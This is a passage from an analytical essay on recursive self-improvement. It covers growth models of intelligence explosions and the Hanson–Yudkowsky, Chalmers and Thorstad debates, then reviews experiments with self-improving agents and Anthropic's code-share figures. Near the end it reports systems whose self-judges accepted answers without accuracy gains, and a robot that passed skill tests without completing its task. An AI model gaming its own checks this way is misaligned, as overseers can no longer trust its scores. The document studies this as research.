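Hanson had made a similar complaint about Moravec's equations in 1999, when he described such exercises as attempts to reinvent fifty years of research on economic growth. In the kind of model he preferred, growth depends on several factors, such as population, technology and physical capital. Each factor has an exponent below 1, so increasing one alone brings smaller and smaller gains. But if the exponents add up to more than 1, increasing all the factors together brings increasing returns. For Hanson, the question about any new technology was whether it would raise the sum of the exponents above 1. Yudkowsky's equation has only one factor, the researchers' subjective time, so it can't be used to answer that question.

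Yudkowsky rejected both of Hanson's definitions. He used "adding a recursion" to mean rewriting *y* = *F*(*t*) as *dy*/*dt* = *F*(*y*), which need not produce acceleration. If *F* levels off, the process can stall for a billion years. Hanson replied that one either makes this change or doesn't, so it was unclear how Engelbart's project could have been "insufficiently" recursive. Yudkowsky answered by comparing Engelbart's tools to bonds that paid too little interest to buy many more. Hanson then pointed out that the discussion of Intel contained no differential equations and seemed to return to the idea of a loop.

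I think Hanson was right that Yudkowsky had conflated two ideas. The rewriting rule describes what growth depends on, and a process either follows it or doesn't. The windfall and the Intel test measure how much growth changes when the product improves, and that change can be any size.

Yudkowsky last clarified that recursion is a difference between two versions of a system, so one can't call a single system recursive or not. He then asked whether much better or much worse computers would change Intel's progress tremendously or only by a small fraction. If the change were tremendous, this feedback would probably be the main reason Moore's law is exponential. If it were small, the law would need another explanation, perhaps that Intel spent whatever it took to achieve the same percentage improvement each time because that was what its customers would pay for.

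How strongly each gain feeds back into the next is a clearer question, but it no longer has a yes-or-no answer. Hanson replied that he didn't know where Yudkowsky would draw the line between "tremendous" and "fractional", except perhaps in a very simple model. The comparison between Intel's engineers using computers and uploads running on them works without a line, because the two are far apart on any scale. A real system between them would have a measurable feedback strength, but calling it weak or strong would be a matter of choice.

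Even an accurate measurement of this feedback might not be enough to predict what happens next. Yudkowsky guessed that computers 100 times as powerful would cut the doubling time from 18 months to 17. If every hundredfold gain sped up research by the same 6 per cent, and nothing else got in the way, growth would become infinite only after about 175 years. In Moravec's mixed model, computers instead do a share of the research in proportion to their speed. To produce the same 6 per cent speedup from the first hundredfold gain, they would have to start by doing about 0.06 per cent as much research as people. They would catch up with people in less than 15 years, and growth would become infinite about 18 months later.

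Giving engineers older computers would help to tell these cases apart. In the first case, engineers with ten-year-old machines would need about 19 months per doubling, which is what Yudkowsky guessed. In the second, they would barely slow down, because computers had contributed almost nothing to their progress.

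## When feedback speeds progress up and when it fades

A process can feed back into itself and still lose momentum. Economists often describe such loops with a growth equation:

*dy*/*dt* = *y*ᵖ

Here *y* is the improver's ability and *p* measures the returns on reinvestment. If *p* is 0, progress continues at a constant speed regardless of ability. If *p* is 1, doubling ability doubles the speed. If *p* is 2, doubling ability quadruples the speed, and if *p* is 0.5, it multiplies the speed by only about 1.4. Each process in the table starts at *y* = 1.

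| *p* | Solution | Value at *t* = 0.9 | Time taken by the first three doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + *t*/2)² | 2.1 | 0.83, 1.17, 1.66 |
| 1 | *e*ᵗ | 2.5 | 0.69, 0.69, 0.69 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − *t*) | 10 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 |

All three processes are recursive, but only the last becomes infinite, which happens at *t* = 1. At *t* = 0.9, the other two are close enough that a rough measurement might not distinguish them, but by *t* = 10 one is at 36 and the other at about 22,000. The investor in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, who reinvests a fixed share of the interest on bonds, is an example of *p* = 1.

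"Accelerating" can mean that progress adds more in each unit of time than in the last, or that its percentage growth rises. With *p* = 0.5, progress accelerates only in the first sense, because its percentage growth keeps falling and each doubling takes longer. From here on, "accelerating" means that percentage growth is rising, which requires *p* to be above 1.

### Fermi's atomic pile

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky explained returns on reinvestment by describing the first nuclear reactor. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. Physicists use *k* for the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. A burst of neutrons dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if *k* is above 1.

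On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of the pile until *k* reached 1.0006. The number of neutrons then doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later. Growth was this slow because it depended on the 0.6 per cent of neutrons that emerge late, from the breakdown of fission products. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Doubling takes about 1,155 generations in either case, so the 1,200-fold difference in doubling time comes entirely from the length of a generation.

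Yudkowsky used *k* to describe three possible outcomes for AI:

- In an "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below 1. Easy discoveries run out, and millions of minds like John von Neumann's accomplish only a little more than one.
- In an "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1. AI gradually takes over more of the world's mental work, and the economy grows faster without any one system pulling away. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who expected the economy to double every month to every year.
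- In an "intelligence explosion", *k* is well above 1 even for improvements that take effect quickly. An AI can rewrite its software or acquire more computers without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

To support the last outcome, Yudkowsky pointed to human evolution, which did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He called this comparison an oversimplification. It is some evidence that better brains did not become drastically harder to evolve, but the difficulty of engineering improvements may grow at a different rate.

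He did not offer the pile as an argument that AI would explode. An AI might look for ways around whatever was slowing it down, whereas uranium does nothing to push the control rod back out. The comparison is also of little use for predicting the shape of the curve. A constant *k* above 1 produces exponential growth, even in a bomb, so an explosion in this sense doesn't have to approach infinity.

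### Do logarithmic returns die out?

The case for a fizzle rests on the assumption that each equal gain in performance takes several times as much work as the last, so that returns grow only as the logarithm of the work. Yudkowsky wrote that an AI investing an amount of work *w* would get back log(*w*), then log(*w* + log(*w*)) after reinvesting it, and that this sequence would converge very quickly. For example, if *w* is 1,000, the first three terms are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915.

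But each term adds only the latest return to the original 1,000, as if the AI had thrown away everything it earned before. A reader posted a correction in which the AI keeps its earnings and its total grows at the rate

*dy*/*dt* = log *y*

Dividing by log *y* and integrating gives li(*y*) = *t* + *C*, where li is the logarithmic integral and *C* depends on the starting point. The total therefore grows faster than a straight line but slower than an exponential.

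The same equation can be used to test another of Yudkowsky's remarks. In a comment on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he claimed that making a process recursive slows it down when returns are less than proportional. His example was *y* = log *t*, which becomes *dy*/*dt* = log *y*. In the table, both versions start at 2, and a third process grows constantly at the recursive version's initial speed.

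| Time elapsed | Original, *y* = log *t* | Constant speed | Recursive, *dy*/*dt* = log *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 8.9 | 23.5 |
| 100 | 4.7 | 71 | 495 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 695 | about 7,770 |

The recursive version is much faster, and not only for logarithms. If the speed of progress starts above zero and never falls as ability rises, the total grows at least as fast as a straight line and eventually overtakes any curve that flattens out. Yudkowsky's claim holds only if the process starts at 1 or below, where the logarithm is zero or negative and the total stays constant or shrinks.

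He was closer to the truth about percentage growth, which falls from 35 per cent per unit of time at the start to 1.3 per cent when the total reaches 495. But this decline is gradual, which is hard to reconcile with his view that a process applied to itself should either flatline or blow up. Steady exponential growth requires *p* to be exactly 1, but any *p* between 0 and 1 gives progress that neither stops nor explodes.

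### Chalmers's thesis and Thorstad's doubts

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, filled the gap in Good's argument with the proportionality thesis, that design ability rises in proportion to intelligence. Suppose that people build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves. Because it is also 10 per cent better at design, it can design a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and each successor can do the same. After 49 rounds, the newest machine is more than 100 times as intelligent as people.

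Chalmers pointed out that the thesis only has to hold for one type of system and for a limited number of generations, as long as the gains add up to superintelligence. The argument also doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. It would work for programming ability if better programmers can create still better ones, and if other important abilities rise with it.

Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. If a 10 per cent gain led to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent and so on, the endless series would raise intelligence by only about 21 per cent. He doubted this would happen, because fairly small differences in design ability seem to have large effects. His example was the difference between Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, and an average person, who would have designed nothing important.

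The philosopher David Thorstad replied in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that Turing is a single case from the beginning of computing, before the easy discoveries had run out. One such case can't show that returns will hold up through many rounds of self-improvement. Using him as evidence also confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of his contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

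Thorstad argues more broadly that an intelligence explosion requires implausibly strong growth for an implausibly long time, so its defenders need unusually good evidence. He expects ideas to become harder to find, as they have in medicine. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. He adds that a single bottleneck can slow overall progress, that chips face physical limits, and that more computing power has brought disappointing gains in ability. The largest chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would call computers 33 million times as intelligent.

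He makes a similar objection to Bostrom, who calculated an AI's rate of improvement by dividing the design effort going into it by the difficulty of improving it. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and difficulty falls in inverse proportion, growth follows the equation with *p* = 2. Bostrom supported the assumption about difficulty with Moore's law, assuming chips had improved at a steady rate under roughly constant effort. Thorstad answers that keeping up that pace took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

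The best reply to Thorstad is that ideas do get harder to find, but slowly compared with the growth in transistor counts. An 18-fold increase in research effort is about four doublings, while doubling every two years over the same 43 years would have increased the number of transistors on a chip by more than 21 doublings. If the researchers had been programs whose numbers grew in proportion to transistor counts, there would have been far more of them than the work required. Under that assumption, Thorstad's correction lowers Bostrom's *p* only from 2 to about 1.8.

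This reply also partly answers the point about transistors and intelligence. Computers that are twice as powerful can run twice as many artificial researchers, even if none of them is any smarter. Thorstad's evidence that exponential growth in computing brings only linear gains also depends partly on the scale used to measure those gains. One of his examples is the Elo rating in chess, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that Elo is the logarithm of a player's strength. Every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in points is an exponential rise in odds.

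Still, the reply leaves out chip factories, money and the duplicated effort of huge research teams. It shows that diminishing returns don't rule out an explosion, but Thorstad can reasonably ask for evidence that returns in AI research are high enough to produce one.

### Better software on the same chips

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tries to provide that evidence. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson assume that AI can do all the work of AI research and that the supply of chips then stays fixed, so any further progress has to come from software, such as better training methods or programs that need less computing power.

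In one example, a single program writes one research paper a month. Its first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can run two programs. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If the later doublings take only 3 and 4.5 papers, the times are 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and infinitely many doublings would fit into 8 months if the pattern continued. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last and slows down if it takes more.

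Forethought measures this with *r*, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far. Since the number of artificial researchers rises with efficiency, the exponent in the growth equation is *p* = 2 − 1/*r*, so *p* exceeds 1 exactly when *r* does. The table assumes the first doubling takes one month.

| *r* | *p* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Months to a 32-fold gain |
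|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 times | 31 |
| 0.7 | 0.57 | 1.35 times | 9.9 |
| 1 | 1 | The same | 5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.71 times | 2.8 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 0.63 times | 2.4 |

Progress can therefore be fast even if it slows down over time. With *r* at 0.7, AI software would become 32 times as good in less than a year. Forethought considers this roughly comparable to recent progress from software, hardware and spending combined.

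To estimate *r*, Eth and Davidson compared past improvements in algorithms with the growth of research. Epoch AI, a research group, gave a central estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Other estimates ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. These figures mostly measure efficiency, so Eth and Davidson raised their overall guess to between 1 and 4 to allow for new abilities and improvements made after the main training.

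They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because the past gains came while researchers' computing power was growing rapidly. With a fixed supply of chips, researchers could run fewer large experiments than they were used to, and they might already have found the easiest improvements for machines of that size. Better software lets each experiment use less computing power, and researchers can learn from small experiments, but nobody knows how far this would make up for the lack of new chips. The final range includes both fizzles and explosions, so the evidence makes an explosion plausible without showing that it is more likely than not.

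Another obstacle is that a leading model may take months to train. Eth and Davidson suggest using part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. If training became 30 times as efficient, developers could cut the run to a third of its length and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a better model. They conclude that the need to retrain would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

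### Growth that comes in steps

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but an AI that needs retraining improves in steps. When *p* is 2, the continuous process becomes infinite at *t* = 1. If the gain instead arrives once per unit of time, *y* still grows very fast, from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806, but it is always finite.

Ord's general rule in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* is that ability becomes infinite at a finite date only if it grows without limit over successive rounds and the infinitely many rounds take a finite total time. The total is finite if each round takes half as long as the last, as with the uploads that upgraded at each doubling. If the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, they also keep getting shorter, but their total time grows without limit.

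Larger gains per round can't make up for rounds that shorten too slowly. If round *n* takes 1/*n* years, ability stays finite at every date, even if each round multiplies it by an enormous and rising factor. If the rounds shorten slightly faster, with round *n* taking 1/*n*¹·⁰¹ years, ability becomes infinite in a finite time even if round *n* adds just 1/*n*. Chalmers's thesis therefore can't determine the pace by itself. A gain of 10 per cent per generation produces exponential growth if every generation takes a year, but ability approaches infinity in a finite time if each generation takes half as long as the last.

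Some growth accelerates without ever becoming infinite, even in a continuous model. Ord's example is *dA*/*dt* = *A* log *A*, where *A* is ability. Starting from about 2.7, *A* passes 15 after one unit of time, 1,600 after two and 500 million after three. When ability grows at the rate *f*(*A*), the time it takes to climb through all possible levels is the integral of 1/*f*(*A*). Ability becomes infinite at a finite date only if that integral is finite, which is true for *A*² but not for *A* log *A*.

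The usual equation leaves out this middle group, because any growth faster than exponential becomes infinite in a finite time. Ord thinks the middle group is more realistic, because generation times probably can't approach zero. An AI may rewrite its instructions in seconds, but designing a new training method may take months, and replacing the machines that make chips can take decades. He suggests that progress might speed up while automation shortens each generation, settle into a much faster exponential once generations can't get any shorter, and finally level off.

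### Three definitions and a rough measurement

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, separate three events that people often call by the same name:

| Term | Condition |
|---|---|
| R&D automatability | AI can make technological improvements on its own at least as good as those of human researchers, at equal cost |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI is enough to keep progress in AI accelerating without more human researchers, more computing power or other outside inputs |
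| Intelligence explosion | AI capabilities become infinite in a finite time |

None of these guarantees the next. A laboratory could automate all its research and still slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough, and progress under Ord's equation accelerates forever without becoming infinite. The last definition is much stricter than Good's, since a machine could far surpass human intelligence while its own remained finite. Some measures can also become infinite without anything dramatic happening. Ord notes that the average time a system runs between mistakes becomes infinite when it stops making them, which for a given set of tasks just means a perfect score.

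Cunningham and colleagues describe progress with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows a 1 per cent change in another. In their basic model, better algorithms affect further progress in two ways. They make later discoveries easier or harder to find, and they make AI more capable, which helps with the research. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms speeds up their further improvement by 0.3 per cent through the first route and 0.5 per cent through the second. The total, 0.8, is the *p* of the growth equation, and because it is below 1, progress fades. If the second route contributed 0.9, the total would be 1.2 and progress would accelerate.

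Cunningham and colleagues then estimate how useful AI would have to be for acceleration to sustain itself. They assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year while research effort also triples, which gives a return to research of 1. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and estimate that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points. Acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point raised research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. They calculate a recent figure of about 9 per cent from what one company's engineers reported about their own productivity. They think this is probably too high, but expect the figure to rise.

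The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving. Estimates cited in the paper range from 1.5-fold to 10-fold improvement a year, partly because some cover only the early stage of training and others the whole process. The table keeps the paper's other assumptions.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Threshold per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.37 | 42% |
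| 3 times | 1 | 15% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a figure of 9 per cent would already exceed the threshold. But research effort may now be growing more than threefold a year, because laboratories use much more AI in their research, and that would raise the threshold. The calculation is more useful for showing what to measure than for deciding whether acceleration has begun.

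Even if the measurement is correct, it might apply only to a short burst of progress. Suppose that training depends on two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes training about 1.8 times as efficient overall, and no improvement to that process alone can more than double training's overall efficiency. AI might also improve faster at tasks with easily checked answers, including much of AI research, than at the rest of the economy's work.

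Computing power also poses a problem for Forethought's model. Cunningham and colleagues consider it well established that past algorithms brought larger gains on larger computers. If so, AI systems doing research might find new algorithms that are of little use until someone builds larger computers. But more capable AI also earns more money, which pays for more chips and data. This loop could keep progress accelerating where better software alone would not, though probably more slowly.

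### Should the numbers replace the labels?

Forecasts of how fast AI will improve should use returns on reinvestment and generation time instead of the labels "weak" and "strong". Two self-improving AIs can both be strong in Yudkowsky's sense, even if one has an *r* of 0.7 and slows down while the other has an *r* of 2 and accelerates. A forecast needs both measures, and it also depends on how far they hold as ability rises. Ord warns that an elasticity above 1 over a limited range is only modest evidence of an explosion, because returns could later fall. An elasticity below 1 doesn't rule out an explosion, since returns could later rise.

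The labels "weak" and "strong" still distinguish two sources of feedback that a single growth rate combines. In Cunningham and colleagues' basic model, the route through earlier discoveries corresponds closely to weak self-improvement as Yudkowsky defined it in 2002, and the route through more capable AI to strong self-improvement. A total of 0.8 could come mostly from either route. If a laboratory stopped using AI in its research, it would shut off the route through more capable AI, but its human researchers would still build on earlier discoveries.

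## AI systems that help to build AI

Several research systems now rewrite parts of themselves, and AI companies use their own models to write much of the code for the next ones. Whether these count as weak or strong self-improvement depends on which of the four criteria one applies. The evidence is uneven, because researchers measure how well a system performs much more often than how well it improves.

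### What gets changed

An AI agent consists of a language model and the ordinary code around it, which engineers call the harness. The harness determines what text the model receives, which tools it can use and what information carries over from one step to the next. Editing the harness takes far less computing power than training a new model, so many self-improving agents change only the harness.

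Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system of this kind in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. They began with a simple programming agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from an archive. That agent read the logs of its own attempts at a programming test, proposed one new feature for itself, and added it to its own code. If the new version could still edit code, it joined the archive. High-scoring agents were more likely to be picked, but the system could return to any of them, so a change that lowered the score at first could still lead to a better agent later.

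The Darwin Gödel Machine's name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for real agents, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

On SWE-bench, where a program has to fix reported problems in real software, the share of tasks the agent solved rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agent gave itself features that a human engineer might have added. For example, it learned to view a few lines of a file instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one.

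The language models stayed the same throughout the run. They were a protected level, since they proposed every new feature but no feature could alter them. Afterwards, the researchers tried the best agent with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its SWE-bench score rose to 59.5 per cent without further rewriting. But the original agent scored only 19 per cent with the newer model, slightly less than with the old one. The newer model helped only when the code around it was good enough to make use of it, so it is hard to separate the improver from its tools.

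Some later systems change the model as well. In *MetaRSI / RSI2*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe one they built, MetaRSI-v1, which can edit its harness, create training data from its own attempts at tasks, and adjust its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. They ran it on an open model with 35 billion weights and measured its average score on four tests of programming, science and mathematics. With the same budget each time, editing the harness alone raised the average by 6.6 points, training the model alone raised it by 3.9, and combining all three methods raised it by 10.9.

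The deeper change therefore brought the smaller gain, contrary to Yudkowsky's slogan that deeper changes give more power. But this was a fairly weak test of the slogan, because MetaRSI-v1 trained a small set of extra weights on top of a fixed model, which is far from designing a new one.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses Google's Gemini models to write and revise programs, and it keeps the programs that do best on a fixed test. One of these programs sped up part of Gemini's training. AlphaEvolve thus improved the process that produces the models it runs on, without rewriting itself.

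An AI company as a whole can change everything about its systems, including the model, the training data and the chips. If the company is the "self" that improves, only its employees' brains stay much the same.

### Whether the improver gets better

*What Improves, Who Drives It*, a November survey by Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), defines the improver as the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. A system can improve at its tasks for many rounds while this mechanism stays the same. One of the survey's examples is AIDE², a system from Weco AI.

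AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, an agent works on AI research tasks, such as training a model to reach a higher score. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the inner agent's code. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran AIDE² for eight days. The outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, the system accepted seven, and the inner agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own commercial agent, which people had spent two years developing, scored 0.749 on the same tasks. In two more runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

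The outer agent, Weco's commercial agent, proposed all these rewrites and did not change during the run. In Yudkowsky's 1998 terms, "B" was optimising "A".

AIDE² had produced a better researcher than the one Weco's engineers built, and Srikanth and colleagues then tested whether such an agent would also be better at improving agents. In what they called an ignition test, they put one of the discovered agents in the outer loop and compared it with the commercial agent. Both had to improve the same inner agent, in three runs of 50 steps each. The average final scores were 0.780 for the discovered agent and 0.782 for the commercial one. The discovered agent got close to its final score in about 20 steps instead of 40, but the results varied so much between runs that Srikanth and colleagues considered the comparison inconclusive.

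The ignition test is an example of what Chen, Zhu and Zheng call a swap test in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026). In a swap test, an earlier and a later improver each start from the same system with the same budget, and the researchers compare the results. A more common experiment compares a run in which the improver can change with one in which it can't. Zhang, Hu and colleagues did this with the Darwin Gödel Machine. When the original agent made all the modifications, the gains soon tapered off. Letting the modifying agent change therefore helped, but the experiment doesn't show how much better the later agents were at making modifications, because they also had better code to start from.

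Chen and colleagues examined 114 studies of self-improving systems and found that swap tests are rare. Of the 90 studies that described their own systems as recursively self-improving, 26 claimed to have produced a better improver. Only four of those 26 compared an earlier and a later improver from identical starting points with matched budgets. The later improver did better in three of these studies, and the fourth had mixed results. An AI assistant did much of the initial classification and made many more errors than the human who checked a sample. The count of four is less affected by these errors because another person independently classified all the comparisons between improvers.

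MetaRSI-v1 passed one of these tests. After a first round of improvement, Tan and colleagues made two copies of the system. The original improver worked on one copy, and a version revised by a higher-level agent worked on the other. The original improver added 4.9 points, and the revised one added 7.2. This is good evidence that the improver got better at improving, at least once. It doesn't show whether the revision was worth the resources it used, because the researchers budgeted for it separately. The higher-level agent also stayed fixed, so MetaRSI-v1 still has a protected level.

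Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, tried to build a system that can edit the part of itself that makes improvements. The original Darwin Gödel Machine relies on its task and its method of self-improvement both being programming, so an agent that gets better at one should get better at the other. Getting better at writing poetry, however, wouldn't help an agent edit its own code. The new system combines a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which modifies the code, in a single program that can rewrite both.

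The researchers let this system improve itself at two tasks, judging research papers and designing rewards for training robots. They then moved it to a new task, grading answers to olympiad mathematics problems. To measure only its ability to make improvements, they froze the meta agent and gave it 50 attempts to produce a better grader. The original meta agent's best graders still had a median score of zero, while those from the meta agent that had worked on the first two tasks reached 0.63.

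Chen and colleagues did not count this as a swap test, because the experienced task agent had moved to the new task along with the meta agent. The 3 November version of *Hyperagents* answers this objection with an experiment that moved each agent separately. The score was 0.62 with only the experienced meta agent and 0.10 with only the experienced task agent, so nearly all the advantage came from the better meta agent.

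The starting score of zero makes the gain look larger than it was. The first agent failed because it did not format its grades as required, so some of the improvement came from learning how to submit an answer. Liu and colleagues also point out that two improvers can make the same number of attempts at very different cost. Even so, the original meta agent usually failed to fix the format despite having 50 chances, so the difference in improving ability is real.

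### How strongly the gains feed back

A better improver doesn't guarantee faster progress. Tan and colleagues continued their experiment for five rounds, with the same budget in each. The gain fell from 7.2 points in the second round to 1.4 in the fifth when the improver was revised, and from 4.9 to 0.7 when it wasn't. The revisions raised the total gain from 20.7 to 26.2 points, but improvements became harder to find faster than the improver got better at finding them. With revisions, the average score rose from 40 to about 66 out of 100, so the gains didn't shrink simply because scores were near the maximum.

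They also ran a version that edits only the harness and training records on six leading commercial models, which they tested on command-line tasks. Scores rose by an average of 7.3, 2.8 and 1.2 percentage points in the three rounds. These models started at 80 per cent and had less room to improve, so the share of remaining failures that each round removed is a fairer measure. That share also fell, from about 37 per cent to 22 and then 12.

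The Hyperagents results are similar. When the researchers let the whole system rewrite itself for 200 rounds on the mathematics task, the experienced agents reached 0.64 and those that started from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. Experience gave the agents a head start but not a clearly better final result. Zhang and colleagues write that their experiments "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

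Tan and colleagues explain the fading by comparing their system to an amplifier. It can make better use of abilities its model already has, but knowledge the model lacks has to come from outside. If they are right, loops that only edit a harness or lightly retrain a model will usually fade. A company that trains entirely new models, with more data and more chips, may not face the same limit.

#### Savings at Google

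Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had made an important calculation in Gemini's training 23 per cent faster, which reduced total training time by 1 per cent. These figures imply that the calculation took up about 5 per cent of training time, so even eliminating it would have shortened training by only about that much.

Halving the training time would take 69 separate savings of 1 per cent, so by this measure the feedback is real but weak. The 1 per cent figure leaves out the engineers' time that AlphaEvolve saved and everything else that AI contributes to Google's research, so it measures only one improvement, not the whole feedback loop.

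#### Why the share of code is a poor measure

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published much more striking numbers. According to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. By the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

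The share of code that AI writes is no better a measure of feedback. Suppose an engineer works ten hours a day and spends three of them writing code. If AI instantly writes 80 per cent of that code, she saves 2.4 hours and works about a third faster. If she then has to spend 2.4 hours checking the AI's code, she saves nothing, even though the AI still wrote 80 per cent of it.

Speeding up engineers doesn't necessarily speed up progress in AI, either. An engineer who finishes her code early may still have to wait for an available chip to test it on, and much of the extra code may be for things that nobody would have bothered to build before.

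#### Asking the staff

Companies can also ask their researchers how much AI helps them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed such a survey in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. METR (2026) cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one, and recommended a larger sample and more answer options. Outsiders cannot see much of the other evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relies substantially on non-public material, including internal tests of AI research ability and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

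METR had good reason to distrust people's impressions of how much AI helps them. In a trial it published in July 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to be done with or without access to AI. The programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, yet they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The slowdown is out of date, since they used the much weaker tools of early 2025. But better tools don't necessarily make people better at judging their own speed, so the self-reports behind the 9 per cent estimate by Cunningham and colleagues may also be unreliable.

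#### Taking the tools away

A laboratory could measure the feedback directly by applying the counterfactual test to its own researchers. It might randomly assign similar teams to three groups with equal computing power. One group would use the current model, another the best model from a year earlier, and the third no AI. The laboratory would count each group's useful research results instead of lines of code.

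If the three groups completed 12, 10 and 8 successful projects in the same period, AI as a whole would have sped up research by 50 per cent, but the last year of progress in AI would have added only 20 per cent. The second figure is more useful for forecasting because it measures how much a recent improvement in AI helps to produce the next one.

The group without any AI might give a misleading result, because its members would have to maintain by hand a large body of code that AI had written, and some might be out of practice. They could be slower than they were before AI arrived, just as Intel's engineers might have been unable to simulate their latest chips on old computers. METR also had difficulty repeating its trial with newer tools because many programmers did not want to work without AI. Giving people an older model should cause less resistance, and it avoids most of the distortion.

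A swap test applies the same idea to a program by replacing the revised improver with the old one. This is much easier with a program than with a company, because a program can restart from an exact copy that has no memory of the better tool.

### Who does the work

Anthropic says its engineers still direct the work and review the code, but no longer type it themselves. According to The Decoder, the company believes recursive self-improvement has not yet happened but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". Anthropic uses the term for an AI that designs its own successor fully autonomously, which is a much stricter condition than Yampolskiy's indirect RSI.

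The experimental systems need less day-to-day direction, but people still set them up. Weco's researchers chose the tasks, budgets and language models for AIDE² and wrote the rule for accepting a rewrite. In the main Hyperagents experiments, human-written rules determined which agent to modify next and how to score it. MetaRSI-v1 assigned all its model-based roles to the model it was improving, but it could not change the final tests or the rule for releasing a new version.

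People keep control of the tests partly because a system that could rewrite them might raise its score without improving. Even a system that only judges its own work can have this problem. Chen and colleagues describe one whose built-in judge accepted more and more of its answers while the answers' accuracy on a hidden test stayed the same. In another case, a robot's software repeatedly passed the tests for each new skill but never completed the task those skills were for. A sensible designer might therefore keep the tests under human control even after AI could do all the rest of the work.

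People may also be better than models at deciding what to try. Tan and colleagues designed MetaRSI-v1 so that a human expert could take over any of its supervising roles, such as choosing whether to edit the harness or train the model. They think an expert is "often, at present, a better judge than any model" of whether a failure justifies a training run. These decisions are few compared with the thousands of training records the system produces, so a person could make them without slowing it down much. Tan and colleagues expect people to make a smaller share of these decisions as the system builds up a record of what works.

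How autonomous a system is and how much it speeds up research are separate questions. METR criticised Anthropic's risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. A company that starts worrying about acceleration only once its models can work alone might notice it late.

### Has any system reached the strong level?

In a July 2026 paper on introspection in language models, Zhang and colleagues judged that no deployed system had convincingly achieved strong self-improvement. They observed that most self-improvement loops soon level off and that even the Darwin Gödel Machine depends on external tests. They also argued that fully autonomous self-improvement may require a system to have an adequate description of its own workings, including its weights, and found no evidence that current models have one.

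The later experiments weaken this judgement but don't overturn it. The MetaRSI-v1 swap test and the November Hyperagents results show that a program can produce a better improver without the complete self-description that Zhang and colleagues consider necessary for full autonomy. But both programs are research prototypes, and the judgement was about deployed systems. Anthropic's figures don't settle the question for deployed systems either, because they measure how much code Claude writes, not whether each new version is better at improving the next.

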